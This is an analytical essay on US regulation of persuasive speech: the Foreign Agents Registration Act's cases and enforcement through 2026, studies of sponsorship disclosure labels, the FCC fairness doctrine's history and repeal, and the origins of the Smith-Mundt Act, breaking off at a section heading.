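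An agent must register within ten days of agreeing to the work and report every six months on activities, income and spending, with copies of any contracts. The agent must also file material meant to influence the public within 48 hours. Each item must carry a label naming the agent and the foreign principal and stating that the Justice Department has more information. A wilful violation can lead to five years in prison.

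A registered agent could still hide much of his work. George Sylvester Viereck, a German-born American writer, registered as the correspondent of a Munich newspaper but did not report that he also controlled a small New Jersey publishing house that issued anti-British books. Nor did he report that he supplied isolationist members of Congress with material for speeches, which congressional offices then mailed at public expense. A jury convicted him in 1942 for these omissions.

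The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in March 1943 by five votes to two. Chief Justice Harlan Stone held that the Act, as it stood when Viereck registered, required him to report only what he did for his foreign principal. The trial judge had let the jury convict him for failing to report things he might have done on his own account. Stone refused to extend a criminal law beyond its words, however much Viereck might deserve punishment. He also rebuked the prosecutor for appealing to the jurors' wartime patriotism. Prosecutors retried Viereck that year and won a second conviction. But Stone's distinction is hard to apply when a propagandist agrees with his client, because the same pamphlet can be both a paid job and a sincere opinion.

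### From propagandists to lobbyists

After the war the Justice Department largely stopped enforcing the Act, bringing roughly nine cases through the early 1960s. Congress became interested again because foreign governments had lobbied intensely over how much sugar each could sell in the United States. As Senator William Fulbright put it, "The trench coat has been replaced by the gray flannel suit," so the 1966 amendments concentrated on people trying to influence policy.

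The propaganda labels remained, and the Supreme Court considered them in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian government films, one about nuclear war and two about acid rain. The Justice Department had classified them as "political propaganda", which the Act defined broadly enough to include accurate material. Keene offered survey evidence that showing films classified this way would damage his reputation with voters.

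The Court ruled against Keene by five votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Keene was free to show the films and add any explanation he liked, and that the statute's definition of "propaganda" was neutral. The label on the films did not contain the word. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, argued that most people hear "propaganda" as a condemnation, so the government was discouraging speech by disparaging it. He was surely right about ordinary usage. In 1995 Congress replaced the term with "informational materials".

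That year it also let most lobbyists for foreign companies and individuals register under the ordinary lobbying law instead. Registrations peaked in the late 1980s and then fell sharply, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *Origins and Purpose*, a history by a law firm that follows the Act. They have risen again since 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2019) reports more than 400 active registrants, representing over 600 foreign principals. The Justice Department assumes about 366 registrants in its paperwork burden estimate for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Foreign Agent Supplemental Statement Form Revised*, but this is a planning figure and does not show that the number has fallen.

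The foreign governments with the most registrations are mostly on good terms with Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA): Foreign Principal Locations and Activities in the United States* lists 148 registrations each for Saudi Arabia and Japan between 2001 and 2021, the highest totals. Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Canada came next, and China was ninth. The register is therefore a good record of ordinary lobbying, but the people it was originally meant to expose have the most reason not to register.

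### Prosecutions after 2016

The Justice Department's inspector general counted only seven criminal cases under the Act between 1966 and 2015. Investigations of foreign interference in the 2016 election then made the Act widely known. Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, pleaded guilty in 2018 to a conspiracy that included unregistered lobbying for Ukraine. Within a few years, the department had brought more cases under the Act than in the previous half-century.

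The results were mixed. In 2019 a jury acquitted Gregory Craig, a former White House counsel, of misleading the Justice Department about his work for Ukraine. Other cases ended in settlements. Jenner & Block's *FARA Unit Enters Landmark DPAs to Resolve Lobbyists' FARA Violations* describes agreements in which the department deferred prosecution of two lobbyists, who paid $100,000 and $25,000.

On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The rest of the Act stayed in force, and the Justice Department kept issuing advisory opinions on it. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* finds that the opinions narrowed important exemptions. So the department was interpreting the duty to register more broadly while exposing fewer people to prosecution for failing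 to register.

In 2026, a jury convicted David Rivera, a former Florida congressman, of violating the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). But the Justice Department halted its prosecution of Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst accused of secretly helping South Korea in return for expensive gifts, under an agreement reported in Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*. In August, the department announced plans to finish revising its FARA regulations, with wider exemptions for companies and law firms and clearer guidance on labelling digital media, but gave no date, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026).

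In September the department publicly reminded unregistered agents of the penalties. Wiley, in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), thought this might mean more cases soon, though enforcement had been "relatively quiet" since the previous year. But Cohen, Petersen and Burbage, in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, see an increasingly aggressive approach. Law firms sell advice on complying with the Act, so their warnings deserve some scepticism.

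Several states have passed similar laws. Nebraska's covers agents of designated adversary nations and terrorist organisations, and the Nebraska Attorney General's Office (2026) reported that nobody had registered by 31 March 2026. Nebraska may have no such agents, or they may have ignored the law, and the empty register doesn't show which.

### Whether audiences notice the label

Disclosure can only help people who notice it. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising*, reviewed 21 studies of labels on sponsored material and found that awareness of the labels was rather low. People who noticed the labels were more likely to think of the material as an attempt to persuade. Boerman and van Reijmersdal advise regulators to keep a label visible for at least three seconds and to explain any logo in words.

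The larger body of evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020), which combined 61 papers on product placement, sponsored blogs and similar material. It compared people who saw a disclosure with people who did not, and expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Average correlation with disclosure |
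|---|---|
| Recognising the material as advertising | 0.26 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.26 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or critical thinking | 0.11 |
| Credibility | −0.13 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.11 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.02, not statistically significant |

Labels therefore help people recognise advertising but make them only slightly more resistant to it. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in resistance. The result for intentions draws on more than 137,000 people, so small samples are unlikely to explain it. A sponsor could lose a little goodwill without losing sales.

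A label's effects depend on its wording and timing. The correlation between disclosure and recognising an advertisement was 0.42 when the label used the word "advertising" and 0.20 when it did not. Labels shown after the material damaged the brand's image more than labels shown before or during it. Disclosure hardly affected recognition among children and adolescents, whom regulators often worry about most. The correlation was 0.02 for them and 0.30 for adults, though the figure for the young rests on only ten estimates.

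A label also adds little when people can already guess the source. One experiment varied whether Facebook posts came from a brand or a celebrity and whether they carried the word "Sponsored" (Boerman, Willemsen and Van der Aa, *This Post Is Sponsored*, 2017). The word affected people's awareness that they were being persuaded only when the post came from a celebrity. This supports concentrating disclosure rules on speakers who appear independent, such as disc jockeys or hired experts.

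Nearly all of this research concerns commercial brands, so it is weaker evidence about politics. A reader may care more about a foreign government's role in an article than about a soft drink company's role in a film. Registration can also work without labels, because journalists search the files for contracts and payments and report them to people who would never read the register.

### The argument over who is an agent

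Critics of FARA object mainly to its vagueness. A person can become an agent without a contract or salary, just by acting at a foreign principal's "request". In 1982 a federal appeals court ruled that a request falls somewhere between a command and a plea, which is sensible but gives a cautious charity little guidance. The agent label can also apply to causes far from espionage. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an American non-profit, working under a Norwegian government grant, that filed material for a protest about fires in the Amazon.

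A vague definition lets officials choose their targets. In 1951 the Justice Department prosecuted W. E. B. Du Bois, the 83-year-old Black scholar and civil rights leader, and other officers of the Peace Information Center, which had circulated a petition against nuclear weapons. The government said the Center was the agent of a peace organisation in Paris. The judge ordered an acquittal because prosecutors had not proved the connection, but the Center had already closed.

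Similar worries have returned. In September 2025 the White House signalled that the Justice Department would use what Venable's *From Low Priority to High Stakes* (2025) calls a "notoriously vague statute" to investigate people with foreign ties, particularly in non-profits and philanthropy. Terry argued that prosecutors had unfairly singled her out for work on behalf of a close ally. According to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), the department answered that the Act covers any undisclosed foreign principal, whether friendly or hostile. That reading is correct, but it doesn't explain why prosecutors choose one unregistered person over another.

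Defenders reply that disclosure laws don't suppress any message. Viereck could have published all his books, and Keene could have shown his films to anyone. Disclosure is a large improvement on the Sedition Act, under which people went to prison for their opinions, and it lets audiences take a speaker's interests into account. It also gives foreign governments less reason to complain of censorship.

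The reply is strongest when registration is a light burden. For a small organisation, the lawyers, the six-monthly reports and the risk of prison may be reason enough to refuse a foreign grant or drop a campaign. Registration can also reduce a broadcaster's access to the news. The American company that produced programmes for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, registered in November 2017 under pressure from the Justice Department. RT could still broadcast, but within weeks the committee of journalists that accredits broadcasters in Congress withdrew its passes, because the committee's rules excluded foreign agents.

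Russian officials cited FARA to defend a 2012 law that went much further. It required politically active organisations with foreign funding to register as "foreign agents", and later amendments extended the label to individual journalists and barred anyone with the label from teaching children. The Russian law did not require proof that a foreign principal had directed anyone's work, whereas American prosecutors must show some connection of this kind. Du Bois was acquitted because they failed to do so. Removing the word "request" from FARA would strengthen that protection, but it would also make it easier for a foreign government to keep its helpers off the register by conveying its wishes informally.

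## The American fairness doctrine from 1941 to its repeal

A balance duty such as the FCC's fairness doctrine obliges broadcasters to let an opponent answer, whereas disclosure rules only let an audience know who is speaking. The doctrine's origins lie in the 1930s, when broadcasters and regulators were deciding what to do about one-sided speakers with very large audiences.

### From Father Coughlin to the 1949 report

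The most famous of those speakers was Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan whose Sunday broadcasts reached millions. He supported Franklin Roosevelt at first but later turned against him, and by 1938 was broadcasting antisemitic propaganda. He bought his airtime from individual stations. In 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, adopted a code against selling time for controversial public issues, except for political broadcasts and public forums. Stations were supposed to provide time for such issues free of charge, so that the richest speaker would not dominate. Many of Coughlin's stations stopped carrying him, and he left the air in 1940.

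The code worked against Coughlin because a station could comply simply by refusing to sell him airtime, but it worked against other people too. *In Stark Contravention of Its Purpose* (Bolton, 1987) describes how a station in Columbus, Ohio, refused to sell time for programmes about race, religion or politics. Labour unions complained that the station used this policy to keep them off the air, and in 1945 the FCC ruled that a blanket refusal was inconsistent with the public interest.

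The FCC could say this because every station needed a licence, and the law allowed renewal only if the station served the public interest. Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, show how far that power went. In the 1920s Bob Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, used his station to drive a district attorney and a city prosecutor from office. When the licence came up for renewal, the former prosecutor represented the complainant. The Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, refused to renew it. An appeals court upheld the decision, reasoning that only prior restraint counted as censorship, so a regulator could deny renewal because of past broadcasts.

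The FCC used the same power against editorials. The Yankee Network, a New England chain that had carried Coughlin, broadcast its owners' opinions on its Boston station, WAAB. In 1939 the Mayflower Broadcasting Company, part-owned by a former Yankee employee, applied for WAAB's frequency. According to Lefevre-Gonzalez's *Restoring Historical Understandings of the "Public Interest" Standard of American Broadcasting* (2013), the FCC found that Mayflower lacked the money to run a station. It let Yankee keep the licence on condition that the editorials stopped. But its decision, issued in January 1941, declared that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate", which in effect banned editorials on all stations.

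Samples and Matzko point out that the ban was convenient for Roosevelt. WAAB had criticised the New Deal, newspapers owned about a third of radio stations, and only a quarter of newspapers supported him in 1940. In 1941, at his urging, the FCC also opened hearings on whether newspapers should own stations. It is reasonable to suspect a political motive, but many people outside the government wanted the ban for their own reasons. Pickard (2018) recounts in *The Strange Life and Death of the Fairness Doctrine* that unions and the American Jewish Committee asked the FCC to keep the ban when it reconsidered the policy in 1948. Many of the ban's supporters expected station owners to use editorials to promote the views of large corporations.

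In 1949 the FCC compromised by letting station owners editorialise if they also gave listeners a reasonable chance to hear opposing views. Pickard says reformers saw this as a "consolation prize", while the broadcasters' association celebrated it as a great victory for free expression. Frieda Hennock, the only commissioner to dissent, thought it foolish to let owners editorialise when the FCC had no way to check whether they were impartial, and later events mostly supported her view.

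### What a station had to do

The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* sets out the two duties in the FCC's words:

1. A station must devote "a reasonable portion of broadcast time" to controversial issues of public importance.
2. In doing so it must "affirmatively endeavor" to make its facilities available for contrasting viewpoints held by "responsible elements".

The second duty applied to a station's programming as a whole, so a station could answer an editorial on Monday with an interview later that week. The two sides didn't need equal airtime, and the station chose the speakers, so no particular person had a right to appear. But the station couldn't wait for someone to ask before presenting the opposing view, and it had to carry that view for free if nobody would pay. The FCC made the free airtime requirement explicit in 1963, in a ruling about a station in Cullman,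 Alabama.

In 1967 the FCC added two stricter rules. Under the personal attack rule, a station that broadcast an attack on someone during a discussion of a public issue had a week to notify that person, supply a script or tape, and offer time to reply. Under the political editorial rule, a station that endorsed a candidate had to offer the candidate's rivals time to reply. These rules were easier to enforce than the general doctrine because they specified who could reply and what the station had to send them. They were separate from the equal time rule, which Congress wrote into statute to cover candidates' own appearances.

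The FCC almost never enforced the first duty. Bolton found only one case in which it ruled that a station had failed to cover an issue. In 1976, it held that a station serving a West Virginia community had ignored the vital local issue of strip mining, and told the station to submit a plan for covering it. Broadcasters therefore risked very little by avoiding controversy, but might have to give away airtime if they covered it.

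### From a listener's letter to the licence file

The FCC did not monitor stations for fairness. Until 1964 it considered fairness mainly when it granted or renewed a license. That year it began to accept complaints soon after a broadcast, when the station could still act on them.

According to Rowan's *Broadcast Fairness* (1984), a listener who complained under the doctrine had to identify the station, the date and the issue, summarise what the station had broadcast, and explain why the issue was both controversial and important. The listener also had to give grounds for believing that the station had not presented the other side elsewhere in its schedule. This was the hardest requirement, because only a regular listener could meet it.

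An FCC analyst read each letter. About half went no further, many because they were copies of letters to stations or general criticism of broadcasting. About half of the remaining writers received a five-page form explaining what a proper complaint involved, and most of them never wrote again. If a complaint went forward, the staff asked the station to respond, let the complainant answer, and gave the station the last word. The staff then decided whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith. The loser could appeal to the commissioners and then to the courts. The commissioners upheld the staff in all 18 fairness appeals between 1979 and 1981.

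A complaint about motorcycle helmets shows how the doctrine worked in practice. In September 1979 CBS broadcast a ten-minute report on motorcycle safety, and Abate, a motorcyclists' organisation, objected that it was biased in favour of compulsory helmets. CBS offered to record a 45-second reply without promising to air it. Abate refused and sent the FCC articles, testimony and a transcript. The FCC took until September 1980 to ask CBS for a response and until April 1981 to decide. It found that the report had contained 30 seconds in favour of helmets and 15 seconds against, and it could not say that CBS had been unreasonable.

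The FCC had a good reason for counting seconds of airtime. Judging whether one side had received a stronger presentation would have drawn officials further into editing the news. But this meant that a complainant could prove nearly everything in the complaint and still lose.

| Period | Fairness complaints | What the FCC did |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1976 | 49,801 | Questioned the station in about 4 cases per 1,000 and ruled against it in about 1 per 1,000 |
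| 1980 | 10,301 | Questioned 28 stations and ruled against 6 |
| 1981 | 5,932 | Issued 30 rulings, 3 of them against stations |

Rowan, who compiled these figures, warns that 80 to 90% of the "complaints" were telephone calls, which the FCC did not act on without further documents. The success rate for serious written complaints was therefore higher than the rate in the table, though still low. All three adverse rulings in 1981 involved stations that had failed to identify a sponsor properly, so the FCC punished no station for imbalance alone that year.

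A station that lost a fairness complaint usually received a letter admonishing it or asking how it planned to comply. The FCC kept the admonition in the station's file to consider at licence renewal. In theory it could refuse to renew the licence, grant a short-term one as a warning, or revoke it, but Rowan judges the letters meaningless unless some other serious offence had already put the licence in danger.

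These counts of adverse rulings do not measure a chilling effect, although many of the doctrine's defenders have said they make it look harmless. A lawyer for the broadcasters' association told Rowan that stations thought their licences were at risk whenever a fairness complaint arose. The Media Institute, which funded Rowan's book, was critical of broadcast regulation, but his cases do show stations giving way before any formal finding.

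In 1980, the San Francisco station KKHI broadcast 135 advertisements in favour of a ballot measure to repeal rent control, and apparently none against it. Opponents complained, and the FCC wrote to the station twice within about two weeks. KKHI then gave the opponents 42 free advertisements. The doctrine was meant to let voters hear opposing arguments like these, which they might otherwise have missed.

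The same pressure could also keep an argument off the air. When the drinks industry prepared advertisements against a Californian proposal for bottle recycling, the proposal's supporters sent telegrams to 500 stations. They demanded that any station accepting the advertisements give them twice as much time for free as the industry had bought. *"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998), which takes the case from an FCC inquiry, reports that two thirds of the stations then refused the advertisements. The supporters didn't need to win a ruling, because refusing both sides cost a station less than carrying both.

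### One rule for radio and another for newspapers

The Supreme Court had considered this danger in 1969. The case began on 27 November 1964, shortly after Lyndon Johnson defeated Barry Goldwater for the presidency. A small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried a 15-minute programme by Billy James Hargis, an Oklahoma evangelist. For about two minutes Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Goldwater. He said Cook had lost a job for making false charges against city officials and had worked for a publication with Communist connections.

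Cook asked for free time to reply. The station's owner, a minister named John Norris, offered to sell it to him for $7.50 a quarter-hour, the rate Hargis had paid. The FCC ordered Norris to provide the time whether or not Cook could pay, and Norris sued. The FCC and the lower court treated the truth of Hargis's attack as immaterial, as a lawyer explained to the Supreme Court at oral argument. This made the rule easier to apply than libel law, but it also meant that a station owed reply time even when an attack was accurate.

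In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court considered Norris's case together with a challenge to the two 1967 rules, and ruled for the FCC in both by eight votes to none. Justice Byron White first held that the FCC had acted within its powers. Congress had told it to license stations in the public interest and, while amending the equal time rule in 1959, had referred with approval to broadcasters' duty to allow discussion of conflicting views.

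White's First Amendment argument relied on the scarcity rationale. He reasoned that the government could require a licensee to share a frequency, and that the public's right to hear a range of views outweighed the licensee's right to choose which views to air.

The broadcasters replied that stations would avoid controversy if every attack or editorial obliged them to give away airtime. White agreed that this would be serious, but he called the danger speculative because the FCC had assured the Court that it wasn't happening. He said the Court could reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced the amount and quality of coverage. He also thought that the FCC could make timid stations cover public issues, a power it used once.

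Five years later the Court rejected a similar rule for newspapers. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader, was running for the Florida legislature when the *Miami Herald* criticised him in editorials. A Florida law gave candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked them. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the justices unanimously struck the law down. The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) quotes the Court's reasoning that editors facing such a law "might well conclude that the safe course is to avoid controversy".

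The broadcasters had made this argument in *Red Lion* in 1969, and the justices wanted evidence that station managers would behave this way. In 1974 the justices assumed that editors would, and the opinion did not mention *Red Lion*. Only the scarcity of broadcast frequencies could justify the difference, and that defence was weak by then, since many American cities had several radio stations and only one daily newspaper. The FCC's report points out that a reply also disrupts a broadcaster more, because a station can't add an hour to the day the way a newspaper can add a page.

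### The campaign against right-wing radio

The Democratic Party had helped create the Red Lion case, but neither the justices nor the public knew this in 1969. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, revealed it in a 1975 book, and historians have since added to his account.

By the early 1960s, small independent stations were selling cheap airtime to conservative preachers and commentators. Carl McIntire, a fundamentalist minister in New Jersey, had the largest operation. His program grew from two stations in 1956 to more than 460 in 1963, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. McIntire and others constantly attacked President John F. Kennedy's policies, including the nuclear test ban treaty, which needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

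In 1963 the White House secretly organised a citizens' committee to support the nuclear test ban treaty. Whenever a station broadcast criticism of the treaty, the committee demanded free time to reply and threatened to file a fairness complaint. Kennedy told the new FCC chairman that it was important for stations to be "kept fair". The FCC issued its Cullman ruling that autumn, after the committee asked an Alabama station for reply time and the station tried to charge for it.

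After the Senate comfortably approved the treaty, the Democratic National Committee used the same method in the 1964 election. It paid people to monitor right-wing programmes and handed out kits explaining how to demand airtime. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, later said the strategy was "to challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" in the hope that they would find it "too expensive to continue".

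Cook was part of this effort. The party had employed him to write about the right, and it ordered 50,000 copies of his Goldwater book in advance to make sure a publisher would take it. Party workers heard Hargis's broadcast, told Cook about it, and helped him complain. The party's help did not make his request for a reply illegitimate, since Hargis had attacked him. But the Court thought it was considering one journalist's complaint, and it might have found the danger less speculative if it had known about the campaign.

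Accounts differ on how much airtime the campaign won. Hazlett and Sosa report that 1,035 letters to stations produced 1,678 hours of free airtime in 1964, while Samples and Matzko describe about 1,700 free broadcasts, which would total only 425 hours if each were as long as Hargis's programmes. Johnson's lead over Goldwater was so large that his victory does not show whether the free time won votes. The effect on stations is clearer. A party lawyer reported that small stations would find the programmes "bothersome and burdensome" and start dropping them, and most of the stations that carried Hargis did drop him.

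The doctrine made it less profitable for stations to air Hargis. A station that sold him a quarter-hour for $7.50 and then gave Cook another for free earned $7.50 from two slots, before legal fees. A network could absorb the loss, but a small rural station had a strong reason to cancel Hargis instead. The doctrine cannot be held solely responsible, however, because the administration also directed tax audits at right-wing broadcasters, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

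Republicans learned from the Kennedy administration's willingness to use its power. Jeb Magruder, an aide to President Richard Nixon, admired that willingness, and in 1969 he proposed monitoring news broadcasts and making official complaints to the FCC. Another aide, Charles Colson, pressed network executives in private meetings and reported that they were "very much afraid of us". After *The Washington Post* investigated the Watergate burglary, Nixon's allies challenged the licences of the newspaper's Florida television stations. Much of this pressure came from the government's control of licences and would have been possible without the fairness doctrine, but the doctrine made it look more respectable because officials could say they were only asking for fairness.

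### The station that lost its licence

Critics of the doctrine most often cite WXUR in Media, Pennsylvania, which belonged to a seminary headed by McIntire. On one call-in programme, a caller blamed Jews for sending obscene material through the post, and the host enthusiastically agreed. The FCC refused to renew the station's licence in 1970, an appeals court upheld the decision in 1972, and the station closed the following year.

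Pickard writes that McIntire is reportedly the only broadcaster to have lost a licence directly because of fairness violations, but Rowan notes that the court relied only partly on fairness and that the FCC never revoked a licence for fairness violations alone. The station's owners had also misled the FCC about the programmes they planned to broadcast. WXUR is therefore weak evidence that imbalance alone could close a station. But managers at other stations who heard that the FCC had taken a right-wing station off the air were unlikely to study the grounds for the decision.

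Samples and Matzko conclude that the Kennedy administration's campaign was the most successful American government censorship of the past half-century. They add that in the 1960s the FCC enforced the strengthened doctrine "without exception" against stations with conservative programmes. This is overstated, because the FCC also applied the doctrine to cigarette advertising in 1967, when it found a CBS-owned station at fault. But there is strong evidence, some of it from the officials themselves, that officials used the doctrine to silence opponents.

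Pickard presents the doctrine as a modest rule that protected listeners. He concedes that its effectiveness is debatable but stresses that it gave local groups a way to hold stations to account. His best example is WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, that interrupted network news about civil rights and whose general manager went on air to urge white people to keep a Black student out of the state university. The FCC wanted to let the station continue, but a federal court took away its licence in 1969 after a long challenge by the United Church of Christ and others. The case involved wider discrimination as well as fairness, but it shows why people shut out by a station would want some legal claim on it.

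Pickard also shows that conservatives were not always hostile to the doctrine. Phyllis Schlafly, who led the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, said that without it her side would not have received even the "measly five percent" of coverage it got. Her account is evidence against seeing the rule purely as a liberal weapon, but it doesn't address the main complaint, that organised groups with lawyers were best placed to use the doctrine and that the parties in power were the best organised of all.

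### How the doctrine ended

By the early 1980s the FCC wanted to repeal the doctrine. Mark Fowler, the chairman appointed by President Ronald Reagan, believed that competition would serve the public better than regulation. In 1981 the FCC stopped requiring radio stations to keep detailed programme logs, which made it harder for a listener to prove that a station's coverage was unbalanced. Bolton calls such changes a repeal in all but name.

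The Supreme Court gave Fowler an opening in 1984. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters*, it noted that critics considered the scarcity rationale obsolete in an age of cable and satellite television, but said it would not reconsider its approach without some signal from Congress or the FCC. The FCC gave that signal in a report the next year, concluding that the public now had many sources of information and that the doctrine "actually inhibits the presentation of controversial issues".

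More than a hundred parties had submitted formal comments to the inquiry. Much of the evidence of a chilling effect came from broadcasters, who wanted the doctrine repealed. Dan Rather of CBS recalled that when he was a young reporter at a radio station owned by a Houston newspaper, the radio journalists worried about what the FCC would think of a story, while their colleagues at the newspaper didn't. Such testimony is believable, but it comes from an interested party and cannot show how many stories stations dropped. The bottle-bill case was better evidence because it involved a specific demand and a large number of refusals.

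The FCC left the doctrine in place in 1985, partly because it was unsure whether it had the power to repeal it. Under the 1959 amendment to the equal time rule, the new exemptions did not relieve broadcasters of their obligation to allow discussion of conflicting views. If that provision had made the doctrine a statute, only Congress could remove it. In 1986 a federal appeals court, in an opinion from the well-known conservatives Robert Bork and Antonin Scalia, ruled that the provision merely recognised the FCC's power to have such a policy.

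Congress responded with a bill to make the doctrine law. It passed by a large margin, with support from conservatives such as Newt Gingrich, but Reagan vetoed it in June 1987. That August the FCC ruled on a complaint by the Syracuse Peace Council, which had accused a New York television station, WTVH, of broadcasting advertisements for a nuclear power plant without presenting the other side. The FCC declined to punish the station and declared that the doctrine violated the First Amendment.

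In 1989 an appeals court upheld the FCC's decision to end the doctrine, holding that the agency could reasonably find it contrary to the public interest. The court did not rule on whether the doctrine was constitutional, so *Red Lion* remained the law even though the rule it had approved was gone. Congress tried again to pass a fairness bill in 1991, but the attempt failed when President George H. W. Bush threatened a veto.

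The personal attack and political editorial rules survived until 2000, when an appeals court ordered the FCC to repeal them because it had still neither justified them nor acted on requests to abolish them. The text of the doctrine stayed in the federal regulations, without force, until 2011. That year Republicans in Congress asked the FCC to remove it, and the FCC deleted it along with more than 80 other media rules.

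### Whether repeal brought talk to the radio

If the doctrine had discouraged stations from discussing public affairs, its removal should have produced more discussion. Hazlett and Sosa tested this with radio formats in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997). Their data, as they explain in their 1998 article, came from an industry yearbook that listed each American station's principal formats, meaning any format it broadcast for more than 20 hours a week. For every year from 1975 to 1995, they sorted these formats into five groups: music, information (news, talk and public affairs), religion, foreign-language or ethnic programmes, and a mixed group.

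| Share of formats | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Information on AM | 4.29% | 27.60% |
| Information on FM | 4.64% | 7.39% |
| Music on AM | 90.8% | 51.7% |
| Music on FM | 89.8% | 79.6% |

On AM, nearly all the growth came after repeal. The share of information formats rose by 20.89 percentage points between 1987 and 1995, from about 6.7%. Statistical analysis showed a significant change in AM programming after 1987 but little effect from the FCC's earlier deregulation. In 1981 the FCC had dropped guidelines that called for AM stations to devote 8% of their time to non-entertainment programming, and informational programming did not decline afterward. Hazlett and Sosa conclude that the fairness doctrine had suppressed informational programming.

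A rival explanation for the growth of talk radio is that music moved to FM, which sounds better. FM overtook AM in share of listening in 1979, and AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Talk suited them because a voice doesn't need high fidelity. This surely explains why the growth was concentrated on AM. It explains the timing less well, because AM stations had been losing their music audience for years before 1987 without turning to talk in large numbers.

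Satellite syndication fits the timing better. In the 1980s satellites made it cheap to send a live programme to hundreds of stations, so a struggling AM station no longer had to pay a local host. Rush Limbaugh's national talk show began in August 1988, a year after the repeal, and many imitators followed. A study that compares the years before and after 1987 will therefore count the effect of cheap national programmes as an effect of the repeal. The repeal probably also made these programmes more attractive, because a station that carried three hours of Limbaugh every day under the old rules would have invited constant demands for replies.

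The doctrine also applied to FM stations, so FM could have served as a check. If fear of the FCC was the main thing keeping talk off the air, talk should have spread on both bands. Information formats' share on FM rose by less than three percentage points in twenty years, which is evidence against the chilling effect as the main explanation. That evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the number of FM stations doubled over the same period. The number of FM information formats roughly tripled, while the number on AM grew about sevenfold. Hazlett and Sosa statistically tested only AM because the yearbook had changed how it reported FM formats, so their analysis lacks the most useful comparison.

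The FCC was ruling against hardly anyone by 1981 and had publicly disowned the fairness doctrine by 1985, yet AM programming changed little until after 1987. Either stations feared the doctrine as long as it existed, whatever the FCC said about it, or something else caused most of the change. Stations had some reason to fear it, since an appeals court had insisted in 1983 that the doctrine had "continuing vitality", and a new FCC chairman could have revived it.

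The study is therefore consistent with a chilling effect but cannot show its size. The refusals in the bottle-bill dispute and the stations that dropped Hargis are more direct evidence, although they mostly concern paid programmes and advertisements. The format counts tell us even less about the doctrine's second duty, to air contrasting views, because the yearbook recorded how stations labelled their programmes. An hour of talk counted the same whether listeners heard one opinion or several. Pickard notes that much of the new talk was right-wing.

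## Keeping government propaganda from the home audience since 1948

The fairness doctrine gave officials influence over what private stations broadcast. Congress has also worried about what officials might broadcast themselves. The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 set up a permanent system for persuading foreigners, and amendments later barred its products from the United States. The yearly spending laws also forbid agencies to pay for "publicity or propaganda" at home without permission from Congress.

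### What the 1948 Act allowed

During the Second World War, the US government ran the Voice of America, a radio service for foreign listeners. In 1945 President Harry Truman closed the wartime agency in charge of it and moved the broadcasts to the State Department, where they continued on temporary funding. The Smith-Mundt Act, named after Senator Alexander Smith and Representative Karl Mundt, gave them a lasting legal basis. It authorised the Secretary of State to spread information about the United States abroad through the press, radio, films and information centres.

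The Act contained very little about Americans' access to the material. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy* explains that members of Congress and American journalists could examine it in English at the State Department. The text neither forbade nor encouraged officials to distribute it more widely. Other sections protected private media by requiring the State Department to use private companies as far as it could. Congress also expected the department to cut back wherever those companies were already supplying enough information.

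### The dispute over its purpose

The debates of 1948 give little support to the idea, often repeated in newspapers, that the Act was meant to protect Americans from their own government's propaganda. Emily Metzgar, a former diplomat, wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that nobody in Congress that year mentioned any harm to Americans who might hear the broadcasts. Armstrong argues in *Rethinking Smith-Mundt* that the limit on domestic distribution was partly a "non-compete agreement" with private media and partly a precaution against the State Department.

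There is good evidence for both motives. In January 1946 the Associated Press stopped selling news to the State Department, and its rival United Press soon did the same. The Associated Press said that government broadcasts would make its reports look like propaganda, yet it kept selling news to Tass, the Soviet state agency. It was also expanding abroad and had commercial reasons to dislike a competitor that gave news away. But the radio networks told Congress that private business could not afford to run the foreign broadcasts, and were happy to keep making programmes for the government.

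Representative Eugene Cox of Georgia distrusted the State Department, which he called "chock full of Reds". The Act required the FBI to investigate everyone who would work on the programme, and the checks were stricter than those for the people who had built the atomic bomb.

Sager (2015), in *Apple Pie Propaganda?*, gives more weight to the fear of propaganda. He points out that Americans were tired of wartime government programmes and that Congress did not want to resemble the Soviet Union. This is plausible as background, but it doesn't explain why Congress wrote this clause. Armstrong's explanation fits better, because the clause let journalists and politicians read everything and left it to them to tell the public.

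### How a habit became a ban

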